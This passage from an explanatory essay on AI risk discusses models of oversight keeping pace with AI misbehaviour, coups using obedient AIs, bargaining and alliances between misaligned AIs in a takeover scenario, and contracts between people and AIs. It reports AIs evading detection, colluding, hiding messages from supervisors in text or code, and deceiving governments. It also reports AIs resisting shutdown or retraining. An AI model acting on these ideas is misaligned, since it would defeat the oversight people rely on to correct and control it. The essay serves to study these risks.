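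The fraction that developers fix also changes. The model divides misbehaviour into problems that developers know about but haven't fixed (b), problems they have fixed (s) and problems they miss (z):

b′ = c(1 − u + h)/F − ρb − b

s′ = ρb − s

z′ = c₀ + acu/F − z

x = s/(b + s + z)

People and cooperative AIs find problems at a rate set by c, and developers fix them at a rate ρ of 1.27. New kinds of AI use add unfamiliar problems at the rate c₀, even if no AI tries to hide anything. Uncooperative AIs add more by avoiding detection, and EleutherAI assumes they are twice as productive at this as cooperative AIs are at monitoring (a = 2). The last term in each of the first three equations accounts for old knowledge covering a smaller share of AI work as that work grows.

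These equations produce two opposing feedback loops. Cooperative AIs help to find problems, which leads to more cooperative AIs, while uncooperative AIs make problems harder to find and so become more common themselves. As evasion grows, x falls from 28% to about 19%, and the uncooperative share settles at about 25%. It would settle at about 16% if x stayed at 28%.

### When oversight keeps pace

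EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk. With the other central values unchanged, developers would have to find and fix about 39% of misbehaviour to hold the share at 10%. Any one of these changes would be enough:

- leakage turns out to be about half the central estimate;
- uncooperative work reproduces itself less than 70% as well as cooperative work;
- developers put about three times as much effort into monitoring;
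- they fix known problems about six times as fast.

Even extremely fast fixing only brings the share down to about 8%, because undiscovered problems can't be fixed. If today's human developers were more careful, the share would begin lower but settle at the same level once AIs did most of the work.

When EleutherAI drew the uncertain values at random from wide ranges, the share stayed below 10% in 35% of the runs. The share usually changed gradually. On the central path, it passes 10% about 1.4 years after AIs start contributing as much as people, and takes more than five years to reach 20%. But among the runs that ended above 20%, a quarter passed 20% within five months of AIs starting to contribute as much as people.

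Visible misbehaviour usually rises with hidden misbehaviour, so it can serve as a warning. If developers see no more visible misbehaviour than today when AIs start contributing as much as people, the chance of staying below 10% rises from 35% to 60%. If they see more, the chance falls to 29%. Every good run in the sample has a bad one that looks almost the same, so a good record never proves that a run will turn out well.

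The starting values are uncertain. EleutherAI uses a misbehaviour rate of 2.5%, observed in tests by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and assumes that developers see half of all misbehaviour. It also treats all misbehaviour as if it reproduced itself in later AIs, which it admits isn't true today. If only a tenth did, the uncooperative share would settle at about 1.5%. Other simplifications make the results too optimistic. Opportunities for misbehaviour to spread may come in bursts, and adding large bursts to the model cut the proportion of runs with an uncooperative share below 10% from 35% to as little as 20%. The model also assumes that developers never correct cooperative work by mistake.

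EleutherAI also applied the model to *AI 2027*, setting leakage at 90% to represent Agent-4. Holding the uncooperative share to just over 10% then takes about 30 times as much monitoring and fixing. EleutherAI thinks the slowdown ending comes close to this. Progress slows about tenfold, which gives developers ten times as long to deal with each advance, and safety spending rises about tenfold. If ten times the spending produces about three times the results, the total improvement is about thirtyfold. So the recovery in the story is possible in the model, but only with far more effort than developers make now.

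EleutherAI's model does not cover the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Companies and governments could come to need people less and less even if oversight kept pace with every AI.

### Owners, advisers and institutions

The simplest reply to these gradual scenarios is that people would still own the companies and elect the governments, so owners could replace an AI if they disliked what it was doing, and voters could remove a government that allowed too much. These rights are valuable as long as courts and police enforce them and people understand what they are choosing, but they may not preserve people's share of power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite their strong starting position. That example fits relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment,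 since a class can lose its dominance and still live well.

Aligned AI advisers could help people notice what they are losing. An honest AI could tell Christiano's investors that their donations had achieved nothing, or warn voters that a new law would make their representatives less important. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest AI delegates that argue for people's interests and keep up with faster negotiations. But people would have to distinguish honest advisers from flattering ones. Knowledge alone also doesn't remove competition, since a country that understands automation is weakening its citizens may still fear falling behind.

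Institutions can adapt too, and often have after earlier technologies took people's jobs. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AIs make and how complex laws have become, taxing AI revenue, and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs, the stronger the reason to evade it, and countries that adopt it alone may become less competitive than those that don't. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) suggests that much of the work would have to happen after companies deploy AI, and would involve managing its place in society and ensuring that people can meet their needs.

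Whether institutions adapt in time depends on how fast AI progresses. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If governments can interrupt it, they gain time to find out which safeguards work. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal for the major powers to agree on a "verified slowdown", which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year.

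### Obedient AIs in the hands of a few

Stronger control over AI is also dangerous, because whoever holds it could use obedient AIs to take power. EleutherAI notes that a regulator would need a huge amount of power to be able to halt all AI development. In *AI 2027*, the White House worries that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful, and the Oversight Committee addresses this by giving government officials a share of control. In the slowdown ending, people avoid a misaligned AI, but the superintelligence is aligned with the committee itself, so a small group commands the most powerful system in the world.

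Seizing a country has always required help from many people, any of whom might refuse. Suppose a plot needs 100 officers, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that all 100 go along is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If 100 copies of one AI do the same jobs, they will probably all make the same choice, so with a 5% chance of refusal the plot has about a 95% chance of getting the help it needs. Kulveit and colleagues add that this obedience is part of AI's appeal to governments. Unlike officials, AIs that stay under control don't build their own power bases or object on grounds of conscience. Automated surveillance could also stop protests before they grow.

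The danger of a coup is greatest with neutral agents, because a benevolent agent that served the whole public would refuse to help. But an AI that can refuse its commanders might also refuse a justified order to shut down, much as Dai feared.

This conflict would ease if an AI accepted a shutdown order from any of several independent bodies but used force only if most of them agreed. No single group could then turn the AI against the others, and a misaligned AI would have to win over every body that could stop it. But any of these bodies could also halt a useful system for its own political advantage, and a country that feared a rival two months behind would be tempted to take the shutdown power away from them.

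## Deals, alliances and conflict between AIs

Suppose aligned AIs hold 40% of the world's power, and two misaligned AIs with different aims hold 30% each. If none of them can make binding agreements, the aligned AIs are the strongest group. If the two misaligned AIs join forces, they hold 60%. If one of them sides with the aligned AIs instead, that alliance holds 70%. The mix of agents is the same in all three cases, but the outcome depends on which of them can make promises that the others have reason to believe.

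### How three AIs divide space

In the AI Futures Project's story of competing superhuman AIs, Agent-4 and the Chinese model Deep-1 are both misaligned, while Elara-3 is aligned and serves the United States. Agent-4 and Deep-1 have different goals, but each expects to end up powerless against the United States if it acts alone. In October 2027 they combine in something like a corporate merger, with hundreds of thousands of copies of both AIs working throughout the leading Chinese company. Agent-4's research insights turn Deep-1 into a much more capable model, Deep-2.

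By December, the United States has narrowly regained the lead. An Iranian drone swarm has struck an American company's data centre, and Russia and China warn that further AI progress could justify a nuclear response. Agent-4 and Deep-2 still put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and they expect to lose their remaining advantages as the United States improves Elara-3. They therefore offer Elara-3 a settlement in which Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 manages the other 25% for the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets more than Agent-4 because it has more computing capacity and the trust of the Chinese government.

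The AIs' different aims make the deal easier. Agent-4 and Deep-2 care little about Earth, so they lose almost nothing by leaving it to Elara-3.

The misaligned pair, Agent-4 and Deep-2, gets three-quarters of space despite its weak position because Elara-3 is more afraid of war and of losing everything. Agent-4 and Deep-2 have little to lose, since they expect the United States to outcompete them and make them irrelevant. They also value control of galaxies so highly that they would risk destruction for a small chance of winning it.

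An example shows how much these attitudes can shift the split. Suppose Elara-3's side values space at the square root of the share it gets, so all of space is worth 1 and a quarter is worth 0.5. If a war would do damage worth 0.4 on the same scale, fighting with a 90% chance of victory is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, the same as getting a quarter of space in peace. The pair values space in proportion to its share, so fighting with a 10% chance of victory is worth as much to it as 10% of space. Any deal that gives the pair between 10% and 75% of space is then better for both sides than war.

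The Nash bargaining solution, a standard way to choose a point in that range, maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. With these numbers, it gives the pair about 45%. If the war did damage worth 0.9, enough to cancel out the whole expected value of fighting, the pair would get about 70%. Fear of war can therefore explain why the pair gets several times as much as its strength suggests, but 75% is still generous.

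### What keeps the promises

Agent-4 and Deep-2 would each like to cooperate for as long as it helps and then seize power alone. Their alliance holds because neither ever becomes strong enough to do so. The settlement with Elara-3 cannot work the same way, because Elara-3 may soon be able to defeat the other two easily, and there is a smaller chance that those two develop a decisive weapon first. The AIs therefore use a series of other safeguards.

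| Stage | What holds the parties to the deal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance of Agent-4 and Deep-2 | Each needs the other | It ends if one can win alone |
| Early 2028 | Governments shut down about 90% of AI computing capacity and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips | Hidden data centres and severe economic damage |
| Later in 2028 | Tamper-resistant devices show whether servers are training AI | Inspectors must still find all the servers |
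| From the end of 2028 | A jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, runs on most of the world's AI chips | It may not have the goals its designers intended |

The first months are especially risky. Legal data centres cannot train new models during this period, so even a few per cent of global computing capacity, if hidden, could support the world's largest training project. Intelligence agencies hope to keep the hidden share below 5%. The United States also has to watch for biological weapons, which requires surveillance on a huge scale.

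Consensus-1 protects the three AIs from one another, as a government protects its citizens. Its public purpose is to enforce an arms control treaty, but the AIs also design it to carry out their division of space. They are fairly but not completely sure that they have given it the right goals, because alignment is difficult for them too.

Most people have no part in the real bargain. Elara-3 tells the White House about it, but Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell the governments that rely on them only about the arms control treaty. Those governments accept Consensus-1 because they misunderstand its purpose and see few other ways to avoid war. Elara-3 later helps to overthrow the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes, whose own AIs had negotiated for themselves and traded away the regimes' interests.

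The writers doubt several parts of this story. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project finds the move from upheaval to a grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, although similar things often happen in the project's wargames. He thinks the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or a world war might have followed. The lead writer does not know whether the deal would be more likely to hold or collapse, and had it hold in the story, largely because that was easier to model. If it collapsed, Agent-4 and Deep-2 would try to take over and a world war would begin.

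The lead writer also tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. He took the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, and is unsure whether its return reflects something true about such conflicts or his own lack of imagination. The temporary safeguards also depend on earlier investment in ways to check what chips are doing. Without that investment, the parties might have had no way to get through the first year.

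### Why bargaining can fail

War destroys things that both sides want, so both would usually prefer some peaceful split. Suppose two AIs are competing for 100 units of resources. The stronger has a 60% chance of winning them all in a war, but each side would lose 10 units by fighting. On average, fighting is worth 60 − 10 = 50 units to the stronger AI and 40 − 10 = 30 to its rival. Any agreement that gives the stronger AI between 50 and 70 units, and its rival the rest, is better for both than war.

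They may still fight if both are too confident. If the stronger AI thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, it will demand at least 70 units. If its rival thinks its own chance is 60%, it will demand at least 50. Together they want 120 units when only 100 exist. In general, a deal is impossible when the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 100% and the excess is larger than the share of the resources that the war would use up.

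Better reasoning would correct some of this overconfidence, but even a perfectly rational AI might risk a war because it doesn't know its rival's strength. Suppose the rival is either weak, with a 20% chance of winning, or strong, with a 60% chance. A weak rival would accept 10 units and a strong one would demand 50.

An AI that offers its rival 50 always gets peace and keeps 50. If it offers 10, it keeps 90 when the rival is weak but has to fight when the rival is strong, and fighting is worth 40 − 10 = 30 to it. If it thinks the rival is weak with 70% probability, the low offer is worth 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 30 = 72 on average, so it makes that offer and accepts a 30% chance of war. The low offer is better whenever the chance of a weak rival is above one-third.

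A strong rival could prevent this by proving its strength, but a weak one has an incentive to claim that it is strong too. AIs might be able to make such claims easier to check by letting each other inspect their code or weapons. But inspection can destroy the advantage it reveals. An AI whose strength comes from knowing about a secret flaw in its opponent's software cannot show the flaw without giving the opponent a chance to fix it.

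Shifts in power can lead to war even when neither side hides anything. Suppose two AIs are competing for resources worth 100 units, and each would lose 10 units by fighting. The first AI has an 80% chance of winning a war today but will have only a 30% chance next year. Attacking now would gain it 70 units on average. Next year its rival could expect 60 units from fighting, so the rival would never accept a deal that left the first AI more than 40. The first AI will therefore attack now unless its rival can give up its future strength or bind itself not to use it. The treaty in the story has to stop AI research because Elara-3's rapid improvement would otherwise give the other two a reason to strike early.

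Binding promises help with this problem but create another. An AI that can bind itself to a peace agreement may also be able to bind itself to a threat. Two AIs that each commit to fighting unless they get 60 of the 100 units will fight, because neither can back down. If each has a 50% chance of making such a commitment before it learns what the other has done, there is a 25% chance of a war that neither wanted. Tools that make AIs' commitments more reliable are therefore safest when AIs use them only after both sides have agreed to the terms.

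### Whether misaligned AIs would side with one another

If misaligned AIs have different aims, people might try to play them off against each other, for example by having them supervise one another and rewarding any AI that reports a plot. An AI that wants paperclips has no loyalty to one that wants to solve mathematical problems, so both might prefer a reward from people to the risks of a conspiracy.

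The main objection is that AIs could negotiate much better with each other than with people. If they learned to specify an AI's goals exactly, they could build a successor that pursued a weighted mixture of their own aims, and check its design before handing over power. People who had not solved alignment could not check the design, so they could not safely join the agreement. The AIs could explain how to check it, but would have little reason to, since sharing with another party would leave less for each AI.

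AIs that reason in similar ways might not need to talk to coordinate, because each could expect the others to reach the same conclusion about whether to cooperate. They could also hide messages from human supervisors in ordinary text or computer code.

The argument also works without such exotic abilities. Colonial powers often hated each other more than they hated the people whose land they wanted, yet they still agreed on how to divide it. Someone trying to set two of these powers against each other might meet each only occasionally, while their diplomats met all the time. At any of those meetings, one power could tell the other about the plan or make it a better offer. AIs would have the same advantage if they exchanged thousands of messages between one conversation with a person and the next.

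People are in a better position if the AIs can't verify one another's promises. The AIs would have to trust that a jointly built successor had the agreed goals and that no partner had secretly altered it. People find this kind of trust hard, and AIs built by different companies might too. An AI that feared betrayal could prefer a modest but reliable offer from people.

In the story, Agent-4 and Deep-2 have a 10% chance of taking over, and they divide their gains two to one in Deep-2's favor. Fighting alongside Deep-2 therefore gives Agent-4 an expected share of about 3.3% of space. If people could credibly promise Agent-4 5%, it would do better to accept. Without Agent-4, Deep-2 would be weaker and might settle for less. People in the story never make such an offer. When Agent-4 joins Deep-1, it already expects that its developers may shut it down or retrain it, so it has little to lose.

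Rewards work best if they go only to the first AI that reports a plot. Competition authorities take a similar approach to illegal cartels, so each member worries that another will confess first. Plots are also harder to keep secret when they need more AIs. If ten AIs each have an independent 10% chance of reporting a plot, the chance that none does is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

This assumes that the AIs have different aims. If the ten are copies of one model, they might all make the same choice, in which case the chance that nobody reports the plot would be 90%. They would also have less to gain from a reward, because each would be nearly as happy for another copy to get what it wanted. Nearly all the agents that cooperated in the Hugging Face attack ran the same model.

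AIs that are only partly misaligned might form their own alliance. If each shares some human values but differs from the others in what else it wants, human interests are a natural basis for compromise. Such an alliance could be stronger than one between AIs with nothing in common, as long as people do not treat its members as enemies.

### Contracts between people and AIs

People currently have little they can credibly offer an AI, because companies own their AIs and can shut them down or retrain them at any time, whatever a user or an engineer has promised. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that this lack of credible deals makes violence more likely. For example, if an AI's goals overlap with its owner's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the owner has a strong incentive to replace the AI, and the AI has an equally strong incentive to resist.

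They model this as a game in which people and an AI each choose whether to try to disempower the other. The payoffs in the table are illustrative, with people's payoff first in each pair.

| | AI attacks | AI stays peaceful |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| People stay peaceful | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

If the AI stays peaceful, people get 5 by attacking and 3 by leaving it alone. If the AI attacks, they get 1 by attacking too and 0 by not attacking. Attacking is therefore better for people whatever the AI does, and the same is true for the AI. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides attack and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by staying peaceful.

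Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help much, since it already expects people to shut it down. People could give it a legal right not to be shut down, but they couldn't credibly promise to respect that right as AIs became more powerful. Salib and Goldstein also point out that such a right mostly benefits AIs at people's expense, so it may not be enough to make peace attractive to both.

One proposal would give highly capable AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Companies already have these rights, although they are not human and their goals often differ from the public's. An AI could then trade a cancer treatment, for example, for computing capacity to use as it liked. Both sides would gain, because each would value what it received more than what it gave up.

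Suppose that a long series of such trades is worth 5 to each side, and that war would end it.

| | AI attacks | AI stays peaceful |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| People stay peaceful | 0, 5 | 8, 8 |

If the AI stays peaceful, people now get 8 by doing the same and 5 by attacking, so neither side has a reason to break the peace. But each would still attack if it expected the other to. If q is the chance that the other side stays peaceful, the expected payoff is 8q from peace and 5q + (1 − q) from attack, so peace is better when q is above 25%. If trade were worth only 3 to each side, q would have to be above 50%, and if it were worth less than 2, both would always attack.

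A contract not to destroy each other would not have the same effect, because nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it. Ordinary contracts are small enough for courts to enforce, and they protect the peace indirectly by giving both sides a valuable future that war would destroy. Salib and Goldstein suggest that this may also be why countries that trade heavily with each other are less likely to go to war.

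Both sides must depend on the trade for it to keep the peace. Suppose people relied so heavily on the AI that attacking it first was worth only 2 to them instead of 5, while the AI could manage well without people. With this change to the first table, people would prefer peace if the AI were peaceful. But the AI would still attack whatever people did, and people who expected this would attack too.

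AIs may stop needing human work as they improve. Salib and Goldstein answer that trade can continue even if AIs become better at everything, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can design 100 machine parts or inspect 20 machines in an hour, while a person can design one part or inspect one machine. The AI gives up five designs for each inspection it does, while the person gives up only one. If the AI gives the person two designs for each inspection, both gain.

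Comparative advantage makes trade possible, but the gains may be too small to prevent a war. If the land and electricity that support a person would let the AI produce 50 designs an hour, it would gain more by taking them than by trading with the person, which saves it three designs on each inspection. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a wage that people can live on, as Bostrom's comparison with horses shows. Trade is most likely to prevent war while AIs still depend on people for many things, and people could use that time to build other protections.

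Giving AIs private rights might help with these protections, because an AI that owns property has something to lose and a court could fine it for breaking the law. Salib and Goldstein think contract and property rights are necessary for imposing any further legal duties on AIs, though they acknowledge that catastrophic conflict could still occur in many ways.

Peaceful trade could also change who dominates. A misaligned AI that owns property can invest its earnings, and if its wealth grows faster than people's, it can acquire most of the world's resources without breaking a contract. The proposal therefore addresses the danger of war better than the danger that people gradually lose influence.

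### Advice from competing AIs

People may be able to benefit from misaligned AIs without making a deal with each one. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) considers a person who asks several AIs for advice before making a decision. Each AI wants to influence the decision for its own ends, but competition between them can still lead to good advice.

Their main condition is that some weighted mixture of the advisers' aims comes close to the user's own. Let u be the value of an outcome to the user and U₁ to Uₖ its value to each of k advisers, all on a scale from 0 to 1. There must be weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that

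w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₖUₖ + c

differs from u by at most ε for every possible decision and state of the world. No single adviser has to be close to the user, and the user doesn't need to know the weights.

The main result is that, in any Nash equilibrium between the misaligned advisers, the user's payoff is at most 2ε below what one perfectly aligned adviser could provide, assuming that adviser could show the user the best decision. The same limit applies without this assumption if the user tests all the advisers and then relies only on the best one.

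The proof considers what would happen if any adviser switched to perfectly helpful advice. In equilibrium, no adviser can gain by switching, so the advisers' weighted average payoff would not rise. Since that average matches the user's payoff to within ε, perfect advice could improve the user's payoff by at most 2ε. The bound is 2ε because the match can be off by ε in both the present outcome and the alternative.

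Collina and colleagues use the example of a doctor whose AI advisers come from drug companies. Each adviser wants patients to recover but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own company's drug. Suppose there are two companies, and each one's drug suits half of all patients. The right drug is worth 7 to the patient, the wrong one 3, and both together 6. Each adviser values the result as the patient does, but adds 3 if the doctor prescribes only its own company's drug and subtracts 3 if the doctor prescribes only the rival's. These adjustments cancel out, so the average of the advisers' aims is exactly the patient's.

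| | Patient | First adviser | Second adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor gets no advice and prescribes both drugs | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Only the first adviser speaks | 6 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| The advisers compete and the doctor learns the truth | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| The advisers stay silent and share extra profits | 6 | 8 | 8 |

An adviser without competition can recommend its own drug as often as the doctor will still believe it. It does best when 75% of the patients for whom it recommends the drug need it, which leaves patients no better off on average than without any advice. The second adviser then has a strong incentive to speak, because telling the doctor the whole truth raises its payoff from 4.5 to 7.

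In the last row, the companies collude by agreeing to keep the doctor uninformed and charge more for the two drugs together, which is worth an extra 2 to each adviser. Each adviser now gets 8 by staying silent and 7 if the doctor learns the truth. Their aims no longer average out to the patient's, because both gain from a double prescription in a way the patient does not.

If the advisers' aims still averaged out exactly to the patient's, no agreement could make both advisers better off by making the patient worse off. Collusion harms the user when it gives the advisers a common interest that the user doesn't share, or when one adviser can pay another to accept a result it would otherwise oppose. In this example, each adviser would also gain by secretly identifying a few patients who need only its own drug. The cartel therefore needs a way to enforce its agreement, as an alliance of misaligned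 AIs does.

Advisers must also take account of one another. Collina and colleagues describe a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer about a defendant who has a two-thirds chance of being guilty. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer reveals just enough to get every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones acquitted. The judge's average payoff is then 5/3, compared with 2 under full information, even though the lawyers' opposing aims add up exactly to the judge's own.

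Collina and colleagues tested whether a mixture of AIs could match a person's aims by having a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios using 100 variants of a prompt. The best weighted mixture had about 52% less error than the best single variant, and about 75% less in a similar test with film ratings. Simple averages did poorly, and for films the average was worse than the best single variant.

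These tests are only weak evidence about AIs from different companies. All the variants in the ethics test used the same model, which also produced the "human" judgements they were trying to match. Different prompts may produce different errors without revealing a flaw that the model always has.

More advisers help most if their errors are independent. The paper gives a formula for the case where each AI's aims are correct on average but vary randomly. With ten possible decisions and ten states of the world, about 415 AIs would be enough for a 95% chance that the simple average of their aims is within 0.1 of the user's for every decision in every state. But only a few companies train the most capable models, and those models often make the same mistakes.

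Adding more AI advisers doesn't remove an error that they all share. If every AI gives extra weight to decisions that put AIs in charge, every weighted mixture of their aims does too. The advisers might then compete honestly over medicines or films while all recommending that people give AIs more power.

The model also assumes that advisers can influence the world only through the user's decisions, and that their way of answering stays fixed while the user learns how to respond. These assumptions reasonably describe a chatbot that a company has finished training, but not an AI like Agent-4, which can make alliances, change its strategy and act without asking anyone.
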